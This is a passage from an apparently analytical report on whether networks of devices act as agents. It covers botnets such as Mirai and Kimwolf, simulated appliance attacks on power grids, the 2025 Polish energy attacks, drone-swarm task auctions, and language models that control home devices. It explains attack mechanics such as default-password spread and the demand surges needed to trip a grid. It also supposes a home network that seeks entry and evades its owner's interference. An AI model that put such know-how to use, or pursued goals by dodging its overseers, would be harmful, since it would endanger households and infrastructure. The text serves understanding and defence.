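The security technologist Bruce Schneier treats networked devices as parts of a single system, rather than as the separate systems, each with its own rule, described so far. A robot is classically defined as something that senses, thinks and acts. The internet now senses through cameras and thermostats, decides what to do through computers, and acts through motors and vehicles. Schneier concludes that people have been building a robot the size of the world without realising it. His example is driverless cars that use sensors in the road and take instructions from a central system in the cloud, so that the cars form a robot only when taken together.

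Schneier's argument usefully corrects the idea that a robot needs a body of its own. A camera in one country and a valve in another can belong to one control system if a single program reads the first and operates the second. But "senses, thinks and acts" is a loose test, because the kitchen sensor, hub and lamp pass it if checking a list of rules counts as thinking. The argument is strongest where the thinking is unified, as in his fleet of cars. The heater in one house and the lock in the next have different owners and different rules, and an internet connection doesn't give them a common controller.

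Schneier imagines future AI systems that join into a larger intelligence, with each building as a node in a vast power network, "like an ant colony or a human army". An army has commanders who make a plan and pass it down, but an ant colony does not. When ants find a short route to food, they return sooner, so their scent builds up faster on that route and more ants follow it. If something blocks the trail, the colony usually finds another without any ant comparing the routes.

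Like the ant colony, a household network has simple members and no commander, but it lacks the history that makes colonies effective. Over millions of years, colonies whose ants followed rules that worked badly together left fewer descendants. Nobody has selected household rules for how well they work as a group. The resident wrote some and several companies wrote the others, so the rules can interact badly, as in the heater-and-window loop. The averaging sensors are closer to the colony because an engineer chose their rule for its effect on the group.

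### Capacities that belong to the group

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) make a more careful case for agency in groups. Starting from Kenton and colleagues' criterion, they set three conditions for what they call functional agency. The system must generate actions toward some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first. Their central claim is that memory, tools and interaction can enable a system to meet all three to a high degree even if none of its parts does.

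Together, the three sensors can find the average of their readings, which none of them can do alone. So even if no device in a household has a goal, it doesn't follow that the household can't have one. But being able to find an average doesn't make the group an agent, because the sensors contain no representation of what their adjustments lead to and do not adapt when those adjustments start to drive their values apart.

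Miehling and colleagues have in mind groups of language models with tools, which can divide up a task and set one another subgoals. A smart home is not much like this, since a motion sensor can't set a lamp a subgoal. The researchers write that even for language models, emergent capabilities are not automatic, and designers have to provide the properties they depend on. Adding a hundred more smart bulbs to a house adds a hundred more rules, none of which contains a model of outcomes.

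### What a shared goal would look like

The observer of the triangle in Orseau and colleagues' grid had to guess its rule from its movements. In a smart home, the resident can usually read the rules, and the hub's log often shows which rule produced each command. As long as the rules account for every command, assuming that the network has a goal doesn't improve predictions of what it will do, even if the result looks purposeful. A household network would start to look like an agent only if it did things that its rules didn't explain and those things served a common outcome.

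As soon as the resident leaves, the vacuum cleaner moves in front of the sensor and the patio door unlocks. Because this exposes the empty house to burglars, an observer might suspect the network of trying to keep the door open. The resident can test this by removing the vacuum cleaner. A network that runs on rules will then stop unlocking the door until something else moves in front of the sensor. A network with the suspected goal would find another way, perhaps by turning on a fan to move a curtain, or by overheating something until the smoke alarm released the locks. The resident could also jam the bolt. A rule-based network would keep sending the unlock command, while one that was seeking a way into the house would try a window instead.

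One such surprise might be a coincidence or come from a forgotten app. If the network produced the same outcome in several ways, each in response to a different obstacle, that would be hard to explain without a goal. If it also began timing its attempts for when the resident was asleep, that would be evidence of strategic reasoning.

The averaging sensors show why the observer has to try more than one kind of interference. Suppose the sensors have settled on 21, and someone raises the third sensor's value to 27. They then settle on 23, so 21 was never their target. But they would return to agreement after any number of such disturbances, so an observer who stopped there might conclude that agreement was their goal. The observer can tell that it isn't only by changing the constant, which makes the same adjustments push the sensors' values apart.

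The smart home studies found no household that behaves like the second network, but they were designed to find dangerous combinations of rules and did not run this kind of test. If a household ever did behave that way, an investigator would have good reason to look first for someone with the hub's password, or for a language model with permission to issue commands. That person or program would be the agent, and the lamps, locks and heaters would carry out its commands.

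## Botnets and power grids: many devices carrying out a person's plan

A burglar can use a few devices in a smart home to carry out his plan, and the operator of a botnet does the same with hundreds of thousands of hijacked devices. Botnets have mostly harmed other computers. Researchers have used simulations to study whether hijacked appliances could black out a power grid. In December 2025, attackers damaged the control equipment of wind and solar farms in Poland.

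### Mirai

The Mirai malware, which appeared in 2016, spread among cheap cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each infected device tried random internet addresses until another device answered, then tried factory-set passwords that owners seldom change. When a password worked, the infected device reported it to the operator's server, and the operator's equipment installed Mirai on the new device. The new device then started scanning too, and waited for commands.

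These steps are no more sophisticated than a kitchen hub's if-then rules, but the botnet grows quickly because every new device joins the search. If each device led to one more infection a day, a single device would become 524,288 after 19 days. In practice, growth slows as vulnerable devices run out. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of Mirai's history and reports a peak of 600,000 infections. The paper argues that even these novice techniques captured enough low-end devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

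The operator used the devices for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send so much traffic to one target that it can no longer serve its real users. Each camera receives an address and a duration and starts sending. The attack is coordinated because all the devices receive the same order, so a camera needs no information about the others. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that the attacks of September 2016, on a security blogger and the hosting company OVH, reached nearly one terabit (a trillion bits) per second.

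In October 2016, an attack that used Mirai hit Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system, the directory that converts a website's name into the numerical address a computer needs. Many of the websites that relied on Dyn were still running, but browsers could not find them. eSecurity Planet describes a near standstill for many users on the US East Coast. The disruption was short but large in scale, in large part because many companies depended on the same directory service.

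### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Later botnets work in much the same way with more devices. One of them, Aisuru, emerged in late 2024, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site. In October 2025, Aisuru seeded a variant, Kimwolf, which could also infect devices behind a home network's protection, such as digital photo frames. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf exploited. Kimwolf's spread then slowed somewhat, but the operators of other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices.

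On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, cameras and routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record at the time and roughly 30 times the volume of Mirai's attacks in September 2016. Akamai, a network company that helped with the operation, estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf used between 1 and 4 million devices. If all of them joined a 30-terabit-per-second attack, each would need to send only 7.5 to 30 megabits per second, about as much as a few high-definition video streams.

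The number of attack commands attributed to Kimwolf is uncertain. The Justice Department gives more than 25,000, while Security Affairs' *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* gives more than 1.7 billion. The totals probably count different things, such as orders the operator sent and copies of those orders that devices received.

The operators also sold access to the devices, so the same camera could carry out different customers' plans at different times. Some attackers demanded extortion payments. Victims commonly reported losses in the tens of thousands of dollars, and Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) quotes prosecutors as saying that some lost more than a million.

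People also did the reasoning about opponents. In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. He has been charged but not convicted. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he ordered a "swatting" attack, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's door, against Synthient's founder. If the accusation is true, the operator identified a person who was hurting his botnet and tried to intimidate him. The infected photo frames could not have done this, because nothing in them could represent Synthient or its founder.

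### Cleaning up infected homes

Seizing the operator's servers interrupts the commands but doesn't repair the devices. A camera with a factory password still has that password, and another operator may find it. Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting an infected camera removed it, but the camera could soon be infected again if the owner didn't change the password.

Much of the clean-up therefore depends on internet providers, who can match an attacking address to a customer. A provider can notify the customer or quarantine the connection, so that the customer's browser shows only a warning and instructions until someone deals with the device. Devices in a home often share one internet address, so the provider can identify the home more easily than the infected device. The customer may not notice a problem, since an infected camera usually still works. If the manufacturer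 has stopped issuing updates or built in a password that nobody can change, the customer may have to replace the device.

Broadband providers have their own reasons to act. Security Affairs reports that outgoing attacks of more than 1.5 terabits per second from customers' devices seriously disrupted providers. Some floods, at over four billion packets per second, made router hardware fail. The botnet operators had aimed this traffic at other targets, so the damage to the providers was a side effect.

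### A gigawatt of appliances

The devices in these botnets only sent data. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) examines what a botnet of air conditioners, heaters and ovens could do. Supply and demand on a power grid must match almost exactly at every moment, because grids have traditionally had little storage. If demand suddenly rises, the extra energy comes at first from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. Automatic controllers then raise the generators' output within seconds. But if the frequency falls too far before they can act, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage and can cause a blackout.

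The number of appliances needed depends on their power. One gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Switching on 500,000 appliances of 2 kilowatts each at the same time would add that much demand. By Soltan and colleagues' figures, it would take a million air conditioners at 1 kilowatt each or 200,000 electric water heaters at 5 kilowatts each. Only appliances that are off can add demand, so if half of the 2-kilowatt appliances were already running, the attacker would need control of a million.

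Soltan and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances and could switch them all at the same moment, and that all of them were in one grid's area. They first tested a standard model with nine nodes and 315 megawatts of demand. Raising demand by 90 megawatts, or nearly 30%, disconnected all the generators in less than ten seconds. That increase would take 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. A rise of about 20% was dangerous only when the generators had low inertia, meaning that their rotating parts held less energy to slow the fall in frequency.

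For a larger test, the researchers used data on the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. They assumed that the generators would keep the frequency stable and examined the effect of extra demand on the power lines. Physical laws determine how electricity divides among the lines, and operators can do little to redirect it at short notice, so extra demand can overload a line. If that line disconnects, its current shifts to other lines, which may then fail too.

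With the 2008 data, a 1% increase in demand (210 megawatts, or 210,000 air conditioners) started such a cascade, which caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of demand. With the 2004 data, a 1% increase caused one line to fail and nobody lost power, while a 10% increase cut off 46% of demand. One likely reason for the difference is that more of the lines in the 2008 data were already carrying a large share of their capacity.

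An attack could also do harm without causing a blackout. In the worst case that Soltan and colleagues simulated, about a million hijacked air conditioners raised demand by 5%. This increased the cost of running the grid by about 20%, because the operator had to buy power from expensive reserve generators.

Soltan and colleagues list several limitations of their work. They had only public data, which may not represent other grids. They did not fully include the controls that operators use to contain a failure, so their cascades may show the worst case. Air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce. The devices used to attack a grid must also be in the same region, while a camera can take part in an internet attack from anywhere.

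### Adding the grid's defences

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the exercise with a more detailed model of the grid's protections. The most important of these is under-frequency load shedding, in which the grid automatically cuts off some customers, but not hospitals and other critical users, to keep the rest supplied. In the model, it cuts off 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, a total of 15% at 58.9 hertz, and a total of 25% at 58.3 hertz. These cuts all happen before the generators reach the frequencies at which they disconnect quickly, which are 58.0 hertz for two seconds or 57.5 hertz at once.

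Huang and colleagues showed how much the predicted effect of an attack depends on what the simulation includes. They tested a 15% increase in demand on the same nine-node model that Soltan and colleagues had used. When they calculated only the power flows, one line failed. When they also calculated the frequency, but left out load shedding, all three generators disconnected and the whole grid lost power. With load shedding included, the model cut off 15% of demand, the frequency recovered, and every generator and line stayed in service.

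Huang and colleagues then simulated a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 gigawatts of demand.

| Change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 822,000 | Frequency falls to 59.875 hertz; no protection acts |
| 10% increase | Over 8 million | 5% of demand cut off; frequency stabilises |
| 30% increase | About 24 million | Up to 25% of demand cut off; regions run at different frequencies; no generators disconnect |
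| 30% decrease | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects; frequency returns close to 60 hertz |

They also tried a 10% increase followed by a larger decrease. The frequency rose to 61.7 hertz, just below the 61.8 at which generators disconnect immediately. The model's settings also disconnect generators that stay above 61.6 hertz for 30 seconds, so the operator would have had little time to bring the frequency down.

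#### When an overloaded line disconnects

The two studies also treat overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as its load exceeded its rated capacity. Huang and colleagues calculated how long the line's protective relay would wait before disconnecting it:

T = 0.14 × 0.05 / ((I / I_th)^0.02 − 1)

T is the time in seconds, I is the current in the line, and I_th is the relay's threshold, set at twice the line's limit. A line at 2.2 times its limit disconnects after about 3.7 seconds, and one at four times its limit after half a second. A line 10% over its limit is below the threshold, so it stays in service while the operator or the grid's controls reduce the load.

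This is closer to how relays work, but it leaves out other ways a line can fail. Huang and colleagues note that an overloaded line heats up and can sag close to trees or the ground. It may then short-circuit even though the current is too low for the relay in the formula to act.

#### Was the Polish grid unusually fragile?

Huang and colleagues were surprised that a rise of only 1% in demand could cut off most of a country, because operators have to run their grids so that the loss of any single component causes no further failures. This requirement is called the N-1 criterion. The Texas grid, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, and a 1% rise in its peak demand would be only about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the Polish grid, as modelled, did not meet the criterion.

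Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They pointed out that adding demand in thousands of places loads the lines differently from losing one power station, so a grid prepared for the loss of a station isn't necessarily safe from a widespread rise in demand. Huang and colleagues accept that the flows differ, but argue that a 1% increase in demand spread over the whole grid should raise most flows by only about 1%, too little to trip a line in a properly run system.

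Huang and colleagues have the better argument on this point for grids that meet the criterion and whose protections work. Their study doesn't show that every grid meets the criterion at every hour, and they acknowledge that past blackouts have started when a protective device was set wrongly and did not act as expected. Their simulated attack was spread evenly over the grid, and they left attacks concentrated in one area for later work. Outsiders can't rerun their main simulation because the operator required them to keep the grid's identity and layout confidential.

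#### What the numbers imply

Even in their model, an attack could leave many people without power. Shedding 5% of an 82-gigawatt grid removes about 4.1 gigawatts, the demand of roughly two million homes at 2 kilowatts each. By this report's scale, that would be large-scale disruption, even though the grid as a whole had survived. A complete blackout would be much worse, since restarting the grid can take days.

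Getting the devices would be difficult. The 10% attack needs over eight million air conditioners on one grid, more than twice as many devices as the four botnets of 2026 had infected worldwide. Most of those devices were also the wrong kind. If an infected camera or router draws 10 watts, three million of them draw 30 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the 1% increase that the North American grid absorbed without triggering any protection. A botnet can therefore be large enough to overwhelm a website and still have almost no effect on a power grid.

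### The attacks on Polish energy equipment

Attackers in Poland targeted the energy system's own equipment rather than household appliances. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The attacks hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

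At the farms, the attackers damaged control units in the substations that connect the turbines and solar panels to the grid. The distribution network's operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, the attackers tried to erase data on the plant's computers. Security software blocked the attempt, and customers did not lose heating.

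CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to put generation at the farms at risk. But analyses indicated that the Polish grid would have stayed stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped. This fits the N-1 criterion, under which grids keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station.

Seven months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack from the same month, on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents. This attack did affect production, because a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down, interrupting the combined generation of heat and electricity. The plant's staff responded quickly, the outage was short, and heat supplies continued.

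Investigators disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska found a strong overlap with infrastructure used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* notes that this group has links to the Russian security service FSB. The security firms ESET and Dragos suggest that Sandworm, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, may have been involved. Both attributions point to people with a government's resources.

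An earlier attack in Ukraine shows why the type of equipment matters. In December 2015, as Huang and colleagues recount, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and disconnected 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The substations were out of service for three hours. The attackers in Poland reached a similar number of substations, but those collected electricity from wind and solar farms instead of delivering it to homes, and the current kept flowing after the attackers damaged the controllers.

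### Where the seven capabilities were

The table separates what people supplied from what the devices or their software did. The appliance botnet exists only in simulations, so some of its entries are assumptions.

| Capability | Mirai, Aisuru and Kimwolf | Simulated appliance botnet | Attacks in Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | Operators and customers | Assumed attacker | Attackers |
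| Planning | Operators and customers | Assumed attacker | Attackers |
| Strategic reasoning | Operators | Outside the model | Attackers, to an unknown extent |
| Coordination | Devices, through shared commands | Appliances, through shared commands | Attackers, with partly automated software |
| Actuator control | Not needed | Heaters, air conditioners and other appliances | Limited; one plant's turbine stopped |
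| Host compute | Planning in people's heads; simple programs on the devices | Outside the model | Planning in people's heads; software on computers and servers |
| Self-maintenance | Partial, through new infections | Outside the model | None reported in the destructive software |

The first row is right about Mirai, even though an infected camera can go on scanning for weeks as if it had the goal of growing the botnet. Kenton and colleagues' causal criterion gives a way to check. If the police seized the server that receives the camera's reports, scanning would achieve nothing, but the camera would keep trying addresses and sending reports. It follows a rule that served the operator's goal while the server was running.

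A botnet partly maintains itself by copying its program to new devices, which replace those that owners restart or throw away. But the program is fixed, unlike an AI model that can both copy itself and plan. When Synthient's disclosure closed off part of Kimwolf's supply of new devices, the program could not look for another weakness, so any new method had to come from a person. A botnet also depends on households for power and on its operator for working servers.

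The software used in Poland showed the same dependence when one step failed. CERT Polska found that at least part of the destruction was automated and went through the devices in a fixed order. When an attempt on one device failed, the software did not go on to the remaining devices in that part of the network. A planner trying to disable the substation would have moved on to the next device.

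## Drone swarms: machines that plan together toward goals set by people

The destructive software in Poland could not recover when one step failed, but the makers of some drone software say that if defenders shoot down one drone, another takes over its target. That requires a list of tasks and a way to divide it up, which the lamps, cameras and heaters in the earlier cases lacked. People call such a group a swarm, but they also use the word for drones that only fly in formation, which work very differently.

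### Flocking: formation without a plan

In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) animated a flock of birds without scripting every bird's path. He gave each simulated bird three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. Viewers immediately recognised the result as a flock. Reynolds remarks that real flocks also give a "strong impression of intentional, centralized control", although each bird seems to act only on what it perceives around it. Under the second rule, the simulated birds match velocities much as the smart-home sensors average their temperature readings.

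Similar rules work on real aircraft. *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (2018) cites the record at the time, 30 quadcopters flying outdoors with no central controller. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten drones, each responding to only two neighbours. One setting controlled how strongly a drone turned toward those neighbours, and another controlled how strongly it copied their heading. The drones milled about in a loose cluster when copying was weak and all flew in the same direction when it was strong. In the outdoor flights, the change came at a copying strength between 0.1 and 0.2, about twice the value predicted by simulation.

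The group was most sensitive to disturbances near that transition. When the researchers sent in an intruder drone, the ten drones turned together, spread out, and lined up again within seconds. The reaction came from one term in the steering formula, added to the terms for neighbours and navigation. The formula doesn't predict where the intruder will go next, even though the reaction might look like a defensive tactic.

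Flocking also gives every drone the same job. Suppose ten drones have to photograph ten buildings. Reynolds's rules would keep them together, perhaps all above one building, because the rules contain no list of buildings. If one drone crashed, the others would close the gap and fly on.

### Dividing tasks by auction

The drones need a way to decide which of them goes to which building. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) proposed two related methods that need no central computer. The simpler one gives each drone a single task, and the general one, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, gives each drone an ordered list of tasks. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls the bundle algorithm a cornerstone of the field.

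Each drone scores every task, and the score may reflect distance, battery charge or payload. It stores the highest bid it has received for each task and the name of the bidder. It bids on the task with its best score if that bid would beat the stored one, and sends its records to its neighbours. They update their own records and pass the changes on. A drone that has lost a task bids on another.

Take two drones and two tasks, with one task per drone.

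| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A's score | 9 | 8 |
| Drone B's score | 7 | 2 |

Both drones first bid on task 1, A with 9 and B with 7. After they exchange bids, both record A as the winner. B drops task 1 and bids 2 on task 2, which it wins because A already has its one task. The total score is 9 + 2 = 11. If A had taken task 2 and B task 1, the total would have been 8 + 7 = 15. The auction doesn't produce this better assignment because a bid contains only the bidder's score for that task. Switching would lower A's score by one point and raise B's by five, but neither drone compares those two numbers.

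#### How bad the result can be

Under the right conditions, the auction's total is at least half of the best possible total. According to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024), Choi and colleagues proved this by showing that the auction gives the same result as a central planner who repeatedly picks the highest remaining score.

When each drone takes only one task, each winning bid rules out at most two assignments from the best split, one that gives that drone a different task and one that gives that task to a different drone. Neither can be worth more than the winning bid, or the planner would have picked it first. The best split therefore can't be worth more than twice the auction's total. In the example, A's winning 9 rules out the 8 and the 7. The result can come close to the limit. If A's scores were 10 and 9.9 and B's were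 9.9 and 0, the auction would reach 10 out of a possible 19.8. A later algorithm guarantees 63% of the best total for some kinds of scores.

#### What the guarantee depends on

When a drone can take several tasks, it builds a route by adding one task at a time, each at the point in the route where it contributes most. If another drone then outbids it for one of those tasks, the first drone drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it scored the later ones on the assumption that it would keep the one it lost.

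The guarantee requires that a task never becomes more valuable to a drone because of other tasks already on its list. Bids based purely on distance easily violate this condition. If two targets are side by side five kilometres away, a drone must fly five kilometres to reach the first but almost no farther to reach the second, so its bid for the second rises once it has taken the first. A reward that shrinks with every minute before arrival works better, since extra stops can only delay the drone.

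The bids also have to reach the whole team, directly or through other drones, and they have to be genuine. If an enemy captured one drone and made it broadcast a bid of 100 for every task, the others would leave all the tasks to it. The bundle algorithm also has difficulty with tasks that appear or change during a mission, which *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* describes as a primary problem.

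### When messages go missing

If A's bid of 9 never reaches B, B's records still show its own 7 as the highest bid for task 1. Both drones then fly to task 1, and neither does task 2.

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) measured how often a team of robots fails to agree. In one part of their simulation, four stationary robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before setting out. A plan counted as complete if every target appeared exactly once, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The table shows the results from 100 runs for each of five methods.

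| Method | Complete / stable, all messages delivered | Complete / stable, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle algorithm, asynchronous version | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| Bids based on each target's effect on route cost | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| Evolutionary search over whole-team plans | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |
| Each robot predicts some teammates' plans | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Each robot computes the whole team's assignment | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

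The last method sends no messages, so lost messages can't affect it. Every robot received the same correct list of targets and starting positions, ran the same calculation, and got the same answer. The method's perfect score is partly due to this set-up, because drones that had seen different parts of a battlefield would start from different lists and could reach different answers.

A team could still do useful work without agreeing on a plan in advance. In a separate set of simulated missions, the robots kept revising their plans as they moved. The evolutionary search, which had almost never produced a complete plan when half of the messages were lost, finished these missions fastest on average under poor communication, measured by the longest route any robot traveled. That route grew by about 11%, from 21.9 steps with perfect delivery to 24.4 with 40% of messages lost. Some of the extra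 travel was duplicated work. Even under the two methods with the fewest repeat visits, a robot went to an already visited target about 1.4 times per mission.

Real jamming could well do more damage than Lott and Honary found in their simulations. They let through the messages that prevent collisions in every run. They also modelled random losses and fading signals, but a jammer can cut every link in an area at once while also interfering with satellite navigation.

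### Swarms in the field

Ukraine is the best-documented case, and its officials are more cautious about swarms than the companies that sell them. AFP interviewed several Ukrainian officials for a report published in May 2026 in two versions, blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) and The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, said swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said the projects were growing but not large-scale.

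By 6 November 2026, operators were regularly using one form of group control to deliver supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly to an area an operator has marked. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article published in The Straits Times, covers several systems that carry out attacks, and Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe the software of Swarmer, the Ukrainian-American company that Fink heads.

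| System | Drones in a group | Automated | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Not stated | Routes, collision avoidance, flight without GPS | Choice of area; manual flying in the final minutes |
| Swarmer | Three in combat; up to 25 in company tests | Choice of the best-placed drone, flight to the area, sometimes the strike | Choice of target; decision to attack |
| Pasika (Sine Engineering, Ukraine) | Not stated | Flight path, circling over an area | Choice of target; order to strike |
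| Nemyx (Auterion, United States) | "Several" in an official video | Order of attack, replacement of lost drones | Choice of target |
| V2U (Russia) | Not stated | Taking over a target that an earlier drone missed | Not reported |

#### Claims and independent evidence

Most of these details come from manufacturers or from armies that use their products. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they don't say how many involved several drones working together. The Straits Times dates the first reported success of a Swarmer group to September 2025, when one operator controlled a scout and two bombers. That was 17 months after the company began counting missions, so the total probably includes many that most people wouldn't call swarm missions.

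The rest of the evidence has similar gaps. The US Department of War released a video in January 2026 in which Nemyx drones hit targets in quick succession, but the department chose what to show, and a successful demonstration is weak evidence of how reliable the system is. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Samosud calls Pasika highly effective against massed assaults, but this is a user's opinion rather than a measurement. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that the battalion using its cargo system doubled its deliveries within a month. It doesn't give the number of drones or flights before and after, and extra drones or better weather could also have increased deliveries.

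Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who told the conference in Lviv that swarms were "totally overhyped", runs The Fourth Law, which sells a different approach to drone autonomy. The officials who described swarms as small and still in testing are less likely to have been promoting a product, and their description is consistent with Swarmer's reported combat success, which involved three drones.

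Large numbers of drones are not evidence of a swarm. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times says that swarms may have played a role, but that hundreds of pilots flying one drone each could also have carried out such an attack. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on a Ukrainian military news site, criticizes the routine use of "swarm" for large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. A hundred drones following separate pre-programmed routes do not need to exchange messages.

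#### Jamming and lost links

Much of this software is meant to keep drones flying when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The Ukrainian ministry calls its cargo drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, which seems too strong. Flying without GPS removes one thing to jam, but the ministry attributes the drones' performance partly to secure communications, which a strong enough jammer could still interrupt.

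Russia's V2U avoids part of the problem by using cameras. The colour of each drone's wings shows its place in the queue, and each drone watches the one ahead. If the first drone misses the most important target, the second attacks it. A radio jammer can't break this visual link, but smoke, cloud or a sharp turn might. According to The Straits Times, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it then follow.

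Communication also limits the size of a group. Three drones form three pairs that may need to share information, 25 form 300, and 100 form 4,950. Drones can relay messages instead of contacting each other directly, but relaying uses the same radio capacity. In early 2026, some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times expected mature swarms of tens of drones to be two or three years away, largely because such networks are hard to extend.

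None of these accounts includes a figure for how often jamming broke up a group in flight or caused two drones to attack the same target. The simulations are still the best public evidence on how often either happens.

Losing the link can also weaken human control. Fink told AFP that in one mode a pilot takes over for the attack, and in another the operator selects the target and the drones carry out the strike on their own. A lost link would probably prevent an attack in the first mode, but in the second it could prevent the operator from calling one off, for example after noticing civilians nearby. Fink and Westlake acknowledge that once communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence. The strike may then depend on what the operator knew when choosing the target.

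### Capabilities present and missing

A team that uses the bundle algorithm plans in the full sense. Each drone predicts what its route will require, chooses a sequence of tasks, and changes it when another drone makes a better bid. The drones coordinate through messages and control their own actuators, including motors and sometimes weapons. The planning can run on board, as it does on the small computer Auterion fits to its drones. Public accounts rarely reveal which algorithm a military system uses, and colour-coded wings require much less planning than an auction.

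The team also has a goal that persists for the length of a mission, if its software reassigns the work of lost drones. It partly meets Kenton and colleagues' causal criterion. If a headwind made task 1 much slower for drone A, A's score would fall and the team might divide the tasks differently. But if the operator marked an inflatable decoy as a tank, the drones would share out the attack just as efficiently, because they have only a location and a score, and only the operator has the goal of destroying tanks.

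People choose the goals in every attack system in the table that has information on this point. This is partly a matter of policy. Fink said that his company does not want its software to decide what counts as a valid target, and that the technology isn't good enough to trust with that decision. The Fourth Law wants drones to detect and identify targets themselves, which would move more of the decision into software. Even then, a person would choose the category of target and send the drones to look for it.

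The published systems show little strategic reasoning. Swarmer's software responds to danger by taking a drone's chances of survival into account, but Fink and Westlake do not describe software that predicts how defenders will change their behaviour after the first attack. An auction like Choi and colleagues' would hold drones back for the next day only if a programmer included the next day in the scores, and it stops planning when its list of tasks is empty.

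Drone swarms have almost no ability to maintain themselves. A swarm that loses three drones can redistribute their tasks, but people have to build, arm, charge and launch the replacements. A botnet, by contrast, can replace a lost camera by infecting another one. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. Swarm software can reduce the number of pilots, but people still have to do physical work such as changing batteries.

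## A language model in charge of household devices and robots

A language model can turn a request such as "prepare the house for the night" into a list of tasks, then send commands to lamps, blinds and locks. The devices can stay as simple as before because the model does all the planning. Drones in a swarm, by contrast, can divide up a list of targets but need someone to write it for them.

### Finding out what is in the house

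*Agentic AI Operation of Constrained RESTful Environments* (Jimenez, 2026) describes how such a system could work. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force that may never become an internet standard. Jimenez has a working version with 13 types of device in seven rooms, but has not yet tested it on microcontrollers with very little memory.

The agent starts by sending a GET request, in the message format that Shelby specified, to every device it detects. Each device replies with a list of what it offers, such as a temperature to read or a thermostat to set. Another request fetches a description with the unit, the allowed range and the room. The program around the model condenses this into one line per item, for instance a bedroom thermostat that accepts 0 to 35 degrees, and puts the list at the top of the model's input.

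In Jimenez's tests, this list cut invalid commands from roughly one in three to fewer than one in twenty. The list gets longer with every device, so in a large building the program would have to include only the rooms that matter for the request, or let the model look up the details. The model needs only four tools: list the devices, read a value, set a value and watch a value change. These work for any device with a description in the expected format, so a new lamp doesn't require new code.

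### One request, step by step

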